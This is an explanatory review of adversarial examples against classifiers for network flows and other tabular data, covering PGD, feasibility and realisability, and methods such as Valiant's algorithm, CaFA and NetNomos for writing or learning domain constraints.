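# Domain constraints as a defence against adversarial examples in network flows and other structured data

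## Adversarial examples and the rules that network flows obey

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs with added noise that is too faint for a person to notice but makes an image classifier name the wrong object. Many other classifiers work on rows of a table, which may summarise a network connection, a loan application or a set of sensor readings. These rows obey rules. For example, a round-trip time is positive, and a mean packet size equals the number of bytes divided by the number of packets. A *domain constraint* is a rule that every genuine input of a domain satisfies. An altered row that breaks one may not correspond to anything an attacker could send.

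If most adversarial examples are rows that could not occur in real data, the domain's rules protect the classifier without any added defence. Researchers disagree about whether this is so. Some think the rules leave an attacker little room, others think they leave plenty, and a third group thinks the question can't be settled from tables of numbers without real packets and files. Much of the disagreement is about how the attack works and what exactly counts as a rule.

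### The attack, as it came from images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximise a network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can shift the total most by changing every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The total then shifts by ε·m·n, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Each change is tiny, but the changes add up across the thousands of pixels in an image. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit pixel can take, was enough to fool GoogLeNet, an image network.

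A neural network has no single weight per input, so the attacker instead uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input raises the model's loss (its measure of error). Goodfellow and colleagues took one step along the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and it became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) focused on it. PGD works as follows.

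1. Start at the original input *x*, or at a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every feature.
3. Move every feature by a fixed small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the permitted region around *x*, clip it back to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with *L* for the loss, θ for the model's parameters, *y* for the correct label and Π for the clipping,

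$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The permitted region *S* is usually a norm ball, the set of all changes no larger than ε. "Larger" depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many features changed at all. (The "projection" in PGD's name is only the clipping in step 4. In work on constraints the same word means changing an infeasible input until it satisfies the rules, which is a much harder operation.)

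The usual threat model is also *white-box*, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can therefore compute the gradient. This assumption favours the attacker, and Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, liken it to an insider threat and use it as the worst case. PGD's standing as the default test rests on an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so better attacks that rely on gradients alone seemed unlikely. But the test images came from MNIST and CIFAR10, and the region was a plain ball. The experiment doesn't show that PGD behaves as well when other rules restrict that region.

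This set-up suits images. For image classification, Mądry and colleagues choose *S* to capture perceptual similarity. A pixel may take any value from 0 to 255 regardless of its neighbours, and the result is still an image, so an attacker can change each feature independently. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 attack studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that a norm on tabular data measures only numerical closeness. Switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes one feature, the smallest possible ℓ0 change, but yields an applicant whom the bank may rightly refuse.

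### From packets to a flow record

Computers exchange data over a network in packets. A monitoring tool groups the packets that belong to one connection and summarises them in one row of numbers and categories, called a *flow record*. One such tool is Argus. Its manual page, Debian's *RA(1)*, lists many fields that a record can hold, including total duration, packet and byte counts, packets per second, and mean packet size in each direction.

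Most connections use TCP, which opens with a three-message handshake. The client sends a SYN packet, the server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with an ACK. Argus measures the time from SYN to SYN-ACK and from SYN-ACK to ACK, and defines the connection's round-trip time field as their sum.

Here is an invented record. Its packet and byte counts cover what the client sends.

| Feature | Value | Origin |
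|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | read from the packets |
| Packets | 10 | counted |
| Bytes | 6,000 | counted |
| Duration | 2 s | last timestamp minus first |
| Mean packet size | 600 bytes | bytes ÷ packets |
| Packet rate | 5 per second | packets ÷ duration |
| SYN to SYN-ACK | 0.03 s | timed |
| SYN-ACK to ACK | 0.02 s | timed |
| Round-trip time | 0.05 s | sum of the two delays |

A machine-learning intrusion detector takes such a record, typically scales each number to lie between 0 and 1, replaces each category with a set of 0/1 columns, and passes the resulting vector to a classifier. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues trained a typical small detector for *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020). Each record's 41 features became 123 inputs, followed by hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and then five outputs, one for benign traffic and four for kinds of attack. The detector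 labelled about 77% of its test records correctly, in line with other work on the same data. An attacker wants the detector to label a malicious record as benign.

Suppose the invented record is malicious, and the gradient indicates that a smaller mean packet size would make it look more innocent. Suppose also that PGD lowers the mean from 600 to 580 bytes without changing the total bytes or the number of packets. If the detector divides packet sizes by 1,500, that is a step of about 0.013, well inside any ordinary norm ball. But no flow could produce the resulting record, because 6,000 bytes in ten packets gives a mean of 600.

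PGD will almost always produce inconsistent flows like this, because it moves each feature by the same scaled amount and preserves a ratio between three features only by luck. An attacker sending real packets has to keep the features consistent. To get a mean of 580 bytes per packet, the attacker can send 5,800 bytes in ten packets, if the attack works with 200 fewer bytes. If it needs all 6,000, the attacker can add padding and send 6,380 bytes in eleven packets, but then the packet rate rises to 5.5 a second unless the flow also stretches to 2.2 seconds. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls such knock-on changes *side-effect features*. The attacker does not choose them, and they may move the classifier's score in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants.

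### Three limits on one round-trip time

The round-trip time in the record is subject to three limits, and they differ in kind.

A requirement that a feature be positive is a *range rule*, which concerns one feature by itself. Type rules also concern single features. For example, a packet count must be a whole number, and exactly one of the 0/1 columns that encode the protocol must hold a 1. Plain PGD doesn't enforce type rules, so it can produce a count of 10.3 packets.

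It must also equal the sum of the two handshake delays. This rule is a *relation between features*, so a row can be impossible even when each of the three numbers looks normal on its own.

The last limit comes from the attacker's position. If the attacker runs the client and the monitor sits somewhere between client and server, the 0.03 seconds cover the trip from the monitor to the server and back, and the 0.02 seconds cover the trip to the client and back. The attacker can wait a tenth of a second before sending the ACK, which raises the second delay to 0.12 seconds and the round-trip time to 0.15. Lowering the second delay is harder, because each handshake message has to cross the network, which takes one network delay according to *On-the-Fly TCP Acceleration with Miniproxy* (2016). *A Tutorial on Network Security* (2014) explains that the ACK must also confirm the server's starting sequence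 number, which arrives in the SYN-ACK. The client therefore has to wait for the SYN-ACK before sending its ACK, unless it guesses the number.

The path's delay depends on more than distance and the speed of light. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) reports on 2.9 million connections, and the median handshake took 3.4 times as long as light would need for the distance. To get a shorter delay, an attacker would have to rent a machine closer to the target, whereas PGD only subtracts from a number.

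This third limit is *mutability*, meaning which features an attacker can change and in which direction. In the 2020 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues give round-trip time as their example of a feature the adversary cannot control. That is only partly true for an attacker at one endpoint, who can increase round-trip time but not reduce it. Many studies simplify by treating every feature as either mutable or immutable.

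Whoever writes the rules has to know the formulas of the particular extractor, because real records are messier than the invented one. FKIE-CAD's *UNSW-NB15*, an overview of a public flow dataset from 2015, includes ten sample rows. In the first, the source sent 37,552 bytes in 52 packets, a mean of 722.15, but the stored mean is 722, so a rule requiring exact equality would reject a genuine row. The handshake delays of 0.000473 and 0.000117 seconds do add up to the stored 0.00059. In the rows for UDP, a protocol with no handshake, the round-trip time is 0, so the positivity rule must be limited to TCP connections. The bits per second in the first row equal 8 × (37,552 − 722) ÷ 0.201886, which means that the software leaves out the bytes of one average packet, and the textbook formula misses the stored value by about 2%. If a tool treated the packet rate the same way, the invented record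 would show 4.5 packets a second instead of 5.

Even the rule that delays are positive can be broken without an attack. *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017) describes captures in which a SYN-ACK appears before the SYN that it answers, which makes the delay calculated from their timestamps negative. The assumption that every genuine input satisfies the rule is therefore an idealisation, and a defender who rejects records that break the rule will sometimes reject genuine ones.

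### What the domain forbids and what the attacker cannot do

Dyrmishi and colleagues group range and type rules, relations, and mutability under "feasibility". It helps to treat mutability separately, because it depends on who is attacking. For example, the server's operator could delay the SYN-ACK but the client cannot, although both must obey the sum rule.

There are two kinds of limits. Domain constraints hold for every genuine input, whoever sent it, while an *adversary's constraint* comes from one attacker's reach or goal. Mutability concerns reach. The goal adds a further limit when, for example, an attacker floods a server with traffic to overwhelm it, because a flood slowed too far is still a valid flow but no longer does that. Sheatsley and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, handle this by keeping each altered feature within the range already observed for its class. In their illustration,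 denial-of-service records have scaled packet rates between roughly 0.75 and 1.0, and an altered record has to stay in that range. The range is a rough proxy for whether the attack still works, since nobody replays the traffic to check.

A second distinction concerns where the attacker operates. The *problem space* is the set of real objects, such as packets, files or transactions. The *feature space* is the set of numerical vectors that the model receives. A feature mapping φ turns each object *z* into a vector φ(*z*), and Pierazzi and colleagues stress that in most cases the mapping has no simple inverse. The invented record illustrates two reasons for this. First, different packet sequences can yield the same counts and mean (ten packets of 600 bytes, or five of 100 and five of 1,100), so the vector does not determine the packets. Second, some vectors, such as the one with a mean of 580,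 cannot come from any packets.

A vector that satisfies all the stated domain constraints is *feasible*. A vector that some real object would yield, and that this attacker can produce, is *realisable*. If the second handshake delay in the invented record is lowered to 0.005 seconds and the round-trip time to 0.035, the record is feasible, because both numbers are positive and the two handshake delays still add up to the round-trip time. It is not realisable for a client 0.02 seconds from the monitor, whose reply would take longer than 0.005 seconds to arrive. Studies that work on feature vectors can check feasibility directly but have to argue for realisability. Attacks that edit the packets themselves, which *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats as a separate class, start from the traffic rather than the feature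 vector.

### The attack under constraints

Sheatsley and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, put the pieces into one optimisation problem. Write *f* for the classifier, *B* for the norm ball of radius ε around *x*, and *C* for the set of inputs that satisfy the domain constraints, whether an expert wrote those down or an algorithm learned them from data. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

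$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq y, \qquad x+\delta \in B_\varepsilon(x)\cap C.$$

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same problem and adds the rule that only mutable features may change. Limits from the attacker's goal would shrink the set of allowed examples further.

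Three equalities tie the invented record's eight numbers together, one each for the mean, the rate and the round-trip time, which leaves five numbers free to vary. The feasible records within the eight-dimensional ball therefore form a thin five-dimensional sheet (strictly, a set of slices, since packets and bytes come in whole numbers), and a step in an arbitrary direction leaves the sheet at once. The client doesn't control the server's half of the handshake, so it has only four numbers free to vary.

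Even so thin a set can contain adversarial examples. The original record is genuine, so the sheet passes through it, and an attacker can move along the sheet as far as the ball allows. Whether the attack can succeed depends on whether the classifier's boundary crosses the sheet within that distance. The highest loss over the intersection of the sheet and the ball can never exceed the highest loss over the whole ball, so constraints cannot help an attacker who searches perfectly. How much they hinder the attacker has to be measured, and depends on the classifier, the rules and the search method.

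### The data behind the experiments

Four datasets recur in the experiments on that question, three from networks and one from lending.

NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up subset of the data for the KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining contest, with 125,973 training records in five classes. The traffic came from a simulated US Air Force network. According to OpenML, a dataset repository, seven weeks of packets, with attacks mixed in, yielded about five million connection records. The data is more than 25 years old, and Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that it is "somewhat dated". According to the contest's page at UCI, some features, such as the number of failed login attempts, come from the contents of packets, so the header arithmetic of the invented record does not cover them.

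UNSW-NB15, the 2015 dataset sampled above, has about 2.54 million records, 49 features and nine categories of attack. UNSW, the Australian university that built it, describes the normal traffic as real. FKIE-CAD lists that traffic as synthetic, produced by the same commercial generator as the attacks, and criticises the dataset's thin documentation. The capture lasted 31 hours, with one attack a second in the first run and ten a second in the second, rates that are not typical of an ordinary network. Two of the ten sample rows have identical features but different attack labels, "Fuzzers" and "Exploits". The source's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many hops a packet may travel, is 31 in all six benign rows and 254 in all four malicious ones. Ten rows are too few to establish a pattern, but if it held across the training data, a classifier could score well by reading that field alone.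 The records also depend on the software that extracts them. A later version in a different flow format, part of the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*, has 2,365,424 flows, of which 5.4% are attacks.

CTU-13 contains traffic from a university campus, some of it legitimate and some from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Simonetto and colleagues use a version with engineered features. They count 324 immutable features and 360 relations, 326 of them linear, and also cite a 1,500-byte limit on packet size. Both of their classifiers separate the two kinds of traffic almost perfectly on clean data.

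LCLD, the loan data, derives from the records of the lender Lending Club, and the model's task is to accept or reject a credit request. Here Simonetto and colleagues count 94 range rules, 19 immutable features and only ten relations, seven of them non-linear. One of the ten ties the instalment *I* to the loan amount *L*, the interest rate per period *R* and the number of periods *T*:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

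A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. An attacker who asks for slightly less money also has to change the instalment to match. The valid combinations lie on a curve, and changing each feature by a fixed amount will almost certainly miss it.

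## Writing domain constraints down and learning them from data

To check whether an altered row is feasible, a program needs the rules in a form it can evaluate. An expert can write them by hand, or an algorithm can infer them from a table of genuine rows. Either method can produce rules that are too loose, so that impossible rows count as successful attacks, or too strict, so that attacks that would work in practice count as failures and the classifier looks safer than it is.

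### A grammar for hand-written rules

Simonetto and colleagues reviewed the rules that earlier attack studies had used and designed a small language to cover them. The language builds constraints from numeric expressions.

An expression is a constant, a feature's value in the altered or original row, or two expressions joined by plus, minus, times or divide. A constraint compares two expressions (with <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >), requires a feature to take one of several listed values (∈), or joins two constraints with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). "If A then B" can be written as "not A, or B", using ≠ for the "not", because there is no separate "if".

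The rules of the invented flow record look like this, with numeric codes standing for the protocols:

| Rule | In the grammar |
|---|---|
| The protocol is one of those the tool records | protocol ∈ {TCP, UDP, ICMP} |
| A flow has at least one packet | packets ≥ 1 |
| Mean packet size | mean = bytes ÷ packets |
| Packet rate | rate = packets ÷ duration |
| Round-trip time is the sum of two delays | rtt = synack + ack |
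| A TCP flow has a positive round-trip time | (protocol ≠ TCP) ∨ (rtt > 0) |
| The client can delay its ACK but not speed it up | ack ≥ original ack |

The last row is an adversary's constraint, which the language can express because expressions may refer to the original values. The others are domain constraints, and two of them must be changed to fit real records. If the software cuts off decimals, as it may have done when it stored a mean of 722 for 722.15, the equality has to be replaced by two inequalities, with the mean at most bytes ÷ packets and greater than (bytes ÷ packets) − 1. A single-packet flow has a duration of zero, so the rate rule needs an exception to avoid division by zero.

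The loan instalment formula is non-linear, because features multiply one another, and it contains a power, (1 + *R*)^*T*, for which the grammar has no symbol. If a lender offers only terms of 36 and 60 months, an "or" solves the problem. With *q* for 1 + *R*, the rule becomes

$$\left(T=36 \wedge I\,(q^{36}-1)=L\,R\,q^{36}\right)\ \vee\ \left(T=60 \wedge I\,(q^{60}-1)=L\,R\,q^{60}\right),$$

and each power is now a fixed number of multiplications.

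A rule takes a minute to write in this notation but much longer to find, and it is hard to know when to stop looking. Besides the 360 relations in their botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues identified 14 in a set of web addresses (the host name can't be longer than the whole address, for instance) and seven in a set of Windows programs. The counts differ partly because of the features, since a table full of sums and averages has more relations to find. But they include only the rules the team found, and nothing establishes that a list is complete. Any missing rule enlarges the set of rows that pass as feasible. The attacks in that paper use the same lists, turning each rule into a penalty for breaking it.

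### Rules of the form "if the protocol is TCP"

The 2020 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues leaves only part of the work to the expert. The expert picks the *primary features*, whose values limit what other features may be. In network data these are the transport protocols, such as TCP and UDP. An algorithm then fills in the permitted values of everything else. Each constraint has the form

$$\forall x \in X:\quad x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n),$$

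where *k* is a primary feature and each *Y* is the set of values that one feature may take when *k* is present. One such constraint reads: if the protocol is TCP, the port is a whole number from 1 to 65,535. Primary features can also constrain one another. The encryption protocol SSL implies TCP, which then limits the rest.

The algorithm permits a pairing as soon as one training record contains it. For example, it allows TCP flows to have the SYN flag set if any TCP record does, and forbids this for UDP flows if no UDP record does. One corrupted record is therefore enough to permit an impossible pairing. The algorithm also forbids pairings that the protocol allows if the training data lack them. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their adversarial examples obey the "probabilistic constraints of the dataset" as well as the rules of the domain.

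Constraints of this form also cannot tie the mean packet size to the numbers of bytes and packets, because each set *Y* restricts a single feature once the protocol is fixed. The impossible record from the first section, with a mean of 580, therefore satisfies these constraints.

### Valiant's algorithm

For their 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues dropped the hand-picked primary features and used an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. A *clause* is a list of conditions joined by "or", and a record satisfies it by meeting at least one of them. A *constraint theory* is a set of clauses, and a record must satisfy every clause to be accepted. The algorithm starts with all possible clauses and deletes each one that some record in the data breaks. It doesn't need records labelled as impossible, which traffic datasets don't contain.

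The paper illustrates this with flows that each have a protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH for remote login, DNS for name lookup, or NTP for clock synchronisation). The rule to discover is that SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. The example has four observed flows, one for each permitted pair.

A clause lists at least one value for each feature, but never all of them, because every record would then satisfy the clause. There are two possible lists for the protocol and six for the service, so there are twelve clauses at the start. For example, "UDP or {SSH, DNS}" means that the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH or DNS.

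| Observed flow | Clauses that it breaks | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, SSH | UDP or {DNS}; UDP or {NTP}; UDP or {DNS, NTP} | 9 |
| TCP, DNS | UDP or {SSH}; UDP or {SSH, NTP} | 7 |
| UDP, DNS | TCP or {SSH}; TCP or {NTP}; TCP or {SSH, NTP} | 4 |
| UDP, NTP | TCP or {DNS}; TCP or {SSH, DNS} | 2 |

The two remaining constraints are "TCP or {DNS, NTP}" and "UDP or {SSH, DNS}". An SSH flow over UDP violates the first, an NTP flow over TCP violates the second, and the four observed pairs satisfy both. Together they mean that if a flow uses UDP, it carries DNS or NTP, and if it uses TCP, it carries SSH or DNS. This is the rule to be learned.

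The result depends heavily on the data. Without the fourth flow, "TCP or {DNS}" would survive and the theory would wrongly reject every NTP flow over UDP. A corrupted record showing SSH over UDP would make the algorithm delete "TCP or {DNS, NTP}", and nothing would then restrict UDP flows. Valiant's algorithm assumes data without noise, but real captures contain some.

Experts also make mistakes. The main text of the 2021 paper describes NTP as running only over UDP, while an appendix uses it as an example of a service that can run over both TCP and UDP.

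### Turning measurements into bins

A clause lists values, but a byte count or an error rate has too many to list. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore group the values of each continuous feature with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without requiring the number of groups in advance. Each group becomes a bin, such as "from 0.25 to 0.50", and Valiant's algorithm treats each bin as a single value, like SSH or DNS.

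A theory learned from binned values can't capture exact arithmetic. If one bin for mean packet size runs from 500 to 700 bytes, no clause can distinguish a mean of 580 from one of 600, so the theory accepts both the genuine record from the first section and the impossible one. It can capture that flows with many bytes and few packets have large means, but not that the mean equals total bytes divided by the number of packets.

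The theory can also forbid values in the gaps between bins, such as the middle range of a feature that takes only small or large values in the data. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of packet sizes, which tend to be either small or large on the internet. But no protocol prohibits a medium-sized packet, and an attacker can make one by adding padding. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish feasibility from *plausibility*, which means that a row looks realistic given the usual distribution of the data. A theory learned from data this way enforces both to some extent.

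### Soundness, completeness and the parameter *k*

A constraint theory is *sound* if every record it accepts obeys the true domain constraints. It is *complete* if it accepts every record that obeys them. Either property is easy to get without the other. A theory with no clauses is complete because it accepts everything, and a theory that rejects everything is sound because it accepts no invalid records.

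Sheatsley and colleagues trade one property against the other with a parameter *k*, the largest number of values that a clause may list for any one feature. If each feature has *n* possible values, the highest setting is *k* = *n* − 1, at which some clauses leave out exactly one value of each feature. Such a clause rejects only the combination of the omitted values, and it stays in the theory unless that combination occurs in the data. The theory therefore accepts exactly the records in the data, so it is sound but has only memorised them.

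The paper's appendix gives a small example of what happens at lower settings. One feature takes the values A to D and the other takes 1 to 4, so there are 16 possible combinations. The data contain four of them: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1).

| *k* | Combinations accepted | Accepted though never observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | (D, 2), (D, 3), (D, 4) |
| 2 | 5 | (D, 4) |
| 3 | 4 | none |

Raising *k* never readmits a record that a lower setting rejected. If a clause rejects a record, adding to each of its lists one more value that the record doesn't have produces a longer clause that still rejects it. Anything that satisfied the original clause also satisfies the longer one, so no observation deletes the longer clause, and the theory for *k* + 1 contains it.

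The theory is most permissive at the lowest setting, *k* = 1, and can accept too much. Sheatsley and colleagues chose this setting for their experiments, but it can't learn the protocol and service rule that they use to explain the method. Both clauses that survive in that example list two services, so a limit of one value per feature excludes them. Each of the six shorter clauses conflicts with at least one observed flow, so the theory is empty and accepts SSH over UDP.

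### What the algorithm learned, and at what cost

With *k* = 1, a clause names one value for every feature, and the algorithm keeps it if each record in the data has at least one of the named values. The algorithm kept 5,330 of about 10,000 possible clauses for NSL-KDD, the intrusion data from 1999. For Phishing, a set of 10,000 web pages of which half are fraudulent, it kept 1,995.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested the NSL-KDD theory with made-up records that break rules they expected it to contain, instead of reading through its thousands of clauses. The theory contained the rules that a refused connection carries zero bytes and that a SYN packet whose source and destination are identical never gets a reply. It also contained a pattern in which flows with handshake errors towards one service were spread across many destinations. The researchers traced that pattern almost exclusively to probe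 attacks, in which someone scans a network for open services. So the pattern describes how attackers behaved in the data, and an attacker who scans differently can break it without sending anything invalid.

The theory covers only part of each record because the team cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 to keep learning tractable. The cut removed protocol, service and duration, and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

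Learning time is proportional to the number of records times the number of possible clauses. When *k* = 1, the number of possible clauses is the product of the number of values each feature can take.

| Dataset | Records | Possible clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 s |
| NSL-KDD | 150,000 | 10,000 | 180 s |
| CICDDoS2019 (denial-of-service traffic) | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 4,560 s |
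| DREBIN (Android apps) | 120,000 | 560,000 | 8,046 s (estimate) |
| a9a (census data) | 46,000 | 7.6 million | 39,500 s (estimate) |

The method can handle more records, as CICDDoS2019 shows, but each additional feature multiplies the number of clauses. Even if each of the 30 features dropped from NSL-KDD had only two values, restoring them would multiply the 180 seconds by 2³⁰, to about 6,000 years. The times also exclude clustering, which compares data points in pairs and takes far longer than deleting clauses. The whole process took just over three days for NSL-KDD and about a day for Phishing. However, OPTICS can cluster a sample instead, and with 1% of the NSL-KDD training data it consistently recovered 16 of the 18 clusters it found in the full set.

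### Valid records that the theory rejects

Sheatsley and colleagues also learned theories from the training data alone and applied them to the test data. The NSL-KDD theory rejected 401 of the 22,544 test records, which the paper reports as 1.7%. The Phishing theory rejected 14, or 0.45%. All of these are genuine records, so every rejection is a mistake. The paper takes the low rates as evidence that the theories generalise, and suggests that a rise in rejections could warn an operator that the traffic has changed. (What such mistakes cost an operator is a matter for the section on run-time checks.)

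The clause counts look less reassuring. For NSL-KDD, the algorithm kept 5,874 clauses when it learned from the training data alone and 5,330 when it learned from the full dataset. If the bins were the same in both runs, the test records disproved 544 clauses, or 9%, even though the test set is less than a fifth the size of the training set. For Phishing, the count fell by 148 clauses, or 7%. More traffic would probably disprove further clauses.

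A central claim of the 2021 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues is that *k* = 1 represents the *worst-case adversary*, the one with the most freedom, because it yields the most permissive theory. The proof is correct, but it compares only theories that the same algorithm would learn from the same data at different values of *k*. A real attacker's flows have to obey the protocol but don't have to resemble the training data. The attacker can therefore send valid flows that the theory rejects, which the modelled adversary cannot do.

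The 1.7% is a share of ordinary test traffic, so it is hard to tell from it how often that matters. An attacker searches for combinations that the classifier handles badly. Rare but valid combinations are good candidates, and they are also the ones a learned theory is most likely to forbid. In the attack experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues count an adversarial example as correctly classified if it still breaks the theory after an attempted repair (projection with a solver called DPLL). Any valid flow that the theory wrongly forbids can therefore add to the measured protection.

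The theory also errs in the attacker's favour, since low *k* and coarse bins let it accept impossible records. The two errors push measured robustness in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which is larger. So *k* = 1, the most permissive setting of this one learning method, doesn't give an upper bound on what a real attacker can do.

### Denial constraints

Database researchers have long mined tables for rules, mainly to find faulty entries. One such rule is the *denial constraint*, a list of conditions that must never all hold together. For example, "the protocol is UDP and a TCP flag is set" applies to a single row. Other denial constraints compare two rows, such as one that forbids two loans from having the same rate and term while the larger loan has the smaller instalment. This rule follows from the instalment formula, and an algorithm can find it in the data without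 knowing the formula. But it is much weaker than the formula, since an instalment of 333 on a loan whose correct instalment is 332.14 passes unless another loan in the table conflicts with it.

*CaFA* (2025) describes an attack on neural networks for tabular data that uses constraints mined automatically from data with database methods. It perturbs a row with a version of PGD adapted to tables, then projects the result onto those constraints. In tests on three datasets and two network architectures, the mined constraints scored better on soundness and completeness than those of earlier work. Completeness is easier to measure than soundness because it only requires counting the genuine held-out rows that the constraints reject. Measuring soundness requires constructing rows that are known to be invalid.

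With automatic mining, no expert has to study each new table, so such an attack is easy to reuse. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses *CaFA* to keep altered rows valid in three tables on incomes, bank marketing and phishing.

### NetNomos and the coincidence problem

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) say in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* that network traffic needs rules that general table miners can't express. Their example is that a flow's byte count can't exceed 65,535 times its packet count. FastDC, a leading miner of denial constraints, can't express this limit, though it can express the rule that a flow without TCP has no TCP flags. Their own system, NetNomos, can express both, and it can also relate successive packets, as in a TCP handshake.

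More expressive rules mean more candidates to search, so NetNomos restricts the form its rules can take. Every variable has one of five types (time, size, identifier, flag or count), and the system compares only variables of the same type, so it never compares a byte count with a duration. Each comparison has a single variable on one side and a single variable or an aggregate, such as a sum, on the other, with constants allowed. The round-trip rule fits this pattern because it equates one variable with a sum, but the rule for mean packet size does not, because it multiplies two variables.

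NetNomos searches in the opposite direction from Valiant's algorithm, which starts with complete clauses and deletes them. NetNomos scans the data once to record which rows satisfy each simple condition, then looks for small groups of conditions that together cover every row. This avoids testing every candidate rule against every row. In the four flows of the protocol and service example, "TCP" covers the first two, "DNS" covers the second and third, and "NTP" covers the fourth. Together they cover all four, and removing any one leaves a flow uncovered, so "TCP or DNS or NTP" is a rule, the same one as Valiant's survivor "TCP or {DNS, NTP}". Smaller groups give stronger rules because a row has fewer ways to satisfy them.

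Hè and colleagues ran NetNomos for 24 hours on each of four datasets and checked the results against lists of known rules they had compiled from protocol standards and earlier papers. NetNomos missed two rules for a dataset of Netflix video traffic, six for MAWI, a capture from a trans-Pacific internet link, and none for the other two. DuoAI, the most expressive earlier method they tested, found at most 60% of the rules in the same time.

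NetNomos also found a great many rules that were not on any list.

| Dataset | Rules learned | Discarded as meaningless | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDDS (flows in a company network) | 1,203 | 1,150 | 53 |
| Netflix | 11,479 | 10,098 | 1,381 |
| MAWI | 50,989 | 44,859 | 6,130 |
| MetaDC (Meta's data centres) | 5,934 | 5,322 | 612 |

All of these rules held throughout their datasets. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model with access to protocol documents, discarded about nine in ten as coincidences. The researchers tested its reliability on a mixture of known rules and scrambled ones, such as "if the source port is 80, the source port is not 433". When it marked a rule as meaningful, it was right at least 98% of the time, but it also discarded about a quarter or more of the meaningful rules, so the discard rates are somewhat too high. Even so, agreement with the data is weak evidence that a rule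 belongs to the domain. Valiant's algorithm has no such filter, and Sheatsley and colleagues kept every clause that survived.

Some rules that pass the filter are true of only one network. Of the 72 known rules for CIDDS, Hè and colleagues class 30 as deployment rules. One is that no flow runs between two public addresses, which holds because the monitor sat behind the network's gateway. Under one rule for MetaDC, more than 26,700 connections imply congestion or retransmissions, and that threshold is the 90th percentile of Meta's data. Faster links could make the rule false without any attack. Rules like these are useful for generating realistic traffic, which is what Hè and colleagues built the system to do, but they are much less reliable as limits on an attacker than the rule about TCP flags.

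### Generative models and constraint layers

A generative model trains on genuine rows and then produces new ones that resemble them. If it learned the data well enough, its rows would satisfy the domain constraints without anyone having to write them down.

Current generators often break domain rules. Hè and colleagues found that NetShare, a generator built for network traces, produces UDP packets with TCP flags. They used several generators to produce 10,000 samples for each dataset and checked the samples against the known rules. Violation rates were high, and generators designed for networks did no better than general ones for tables. More than half of the rules were each broken by several samples. Equalities are especially hard for a model that outputs continuous numbers. If it generates bytes, packets and mean bytes per packet separately, the mean will almost never exactly equal bytes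 divided by packets, however closely the model matches the overall distribution.

One repair is a *constraint layer*, a final stage that uses fixed formulas to adjust the model's output until it satisfies the stated rules. For the invented record, the layer could keep the generated bytes and packets and recompute the mean as bytes divided by packets. If a value violates an inequality, the layer can move it to the nearest permitted value. A UDP header takes eight bytes, so if a generated UDP flow has ten packets and 60 bytes, the layer would raise the bytes to 80. The order of the corrections matters because changing the bytes also changes the correct mean.

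NetDiffusion, another traffic generator, tries to fix violations after it has produced a trace, but keeps the faulty output if a few attempts fail. Hè and colleagues found that its traces still often violate the rules for handshakes and sequence numbers.

NetNomos enforces its rules while a language model, GPT-2 in the experiments, generates each row. Before each new value, a logic solver works out which values the rules still permit, and the model chooses among those. For example, if five numbers must add up to 100 and the model has written 20, 15, 25 and 30, the solver permits only 10. The checks make generation about five times slower, but the output broke none of the known rules on three of the four datasets. The exception was MAWI, where NetNomos had missed the most rules during learning and so could not enforce them.

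## The case that constraints protect a classifier

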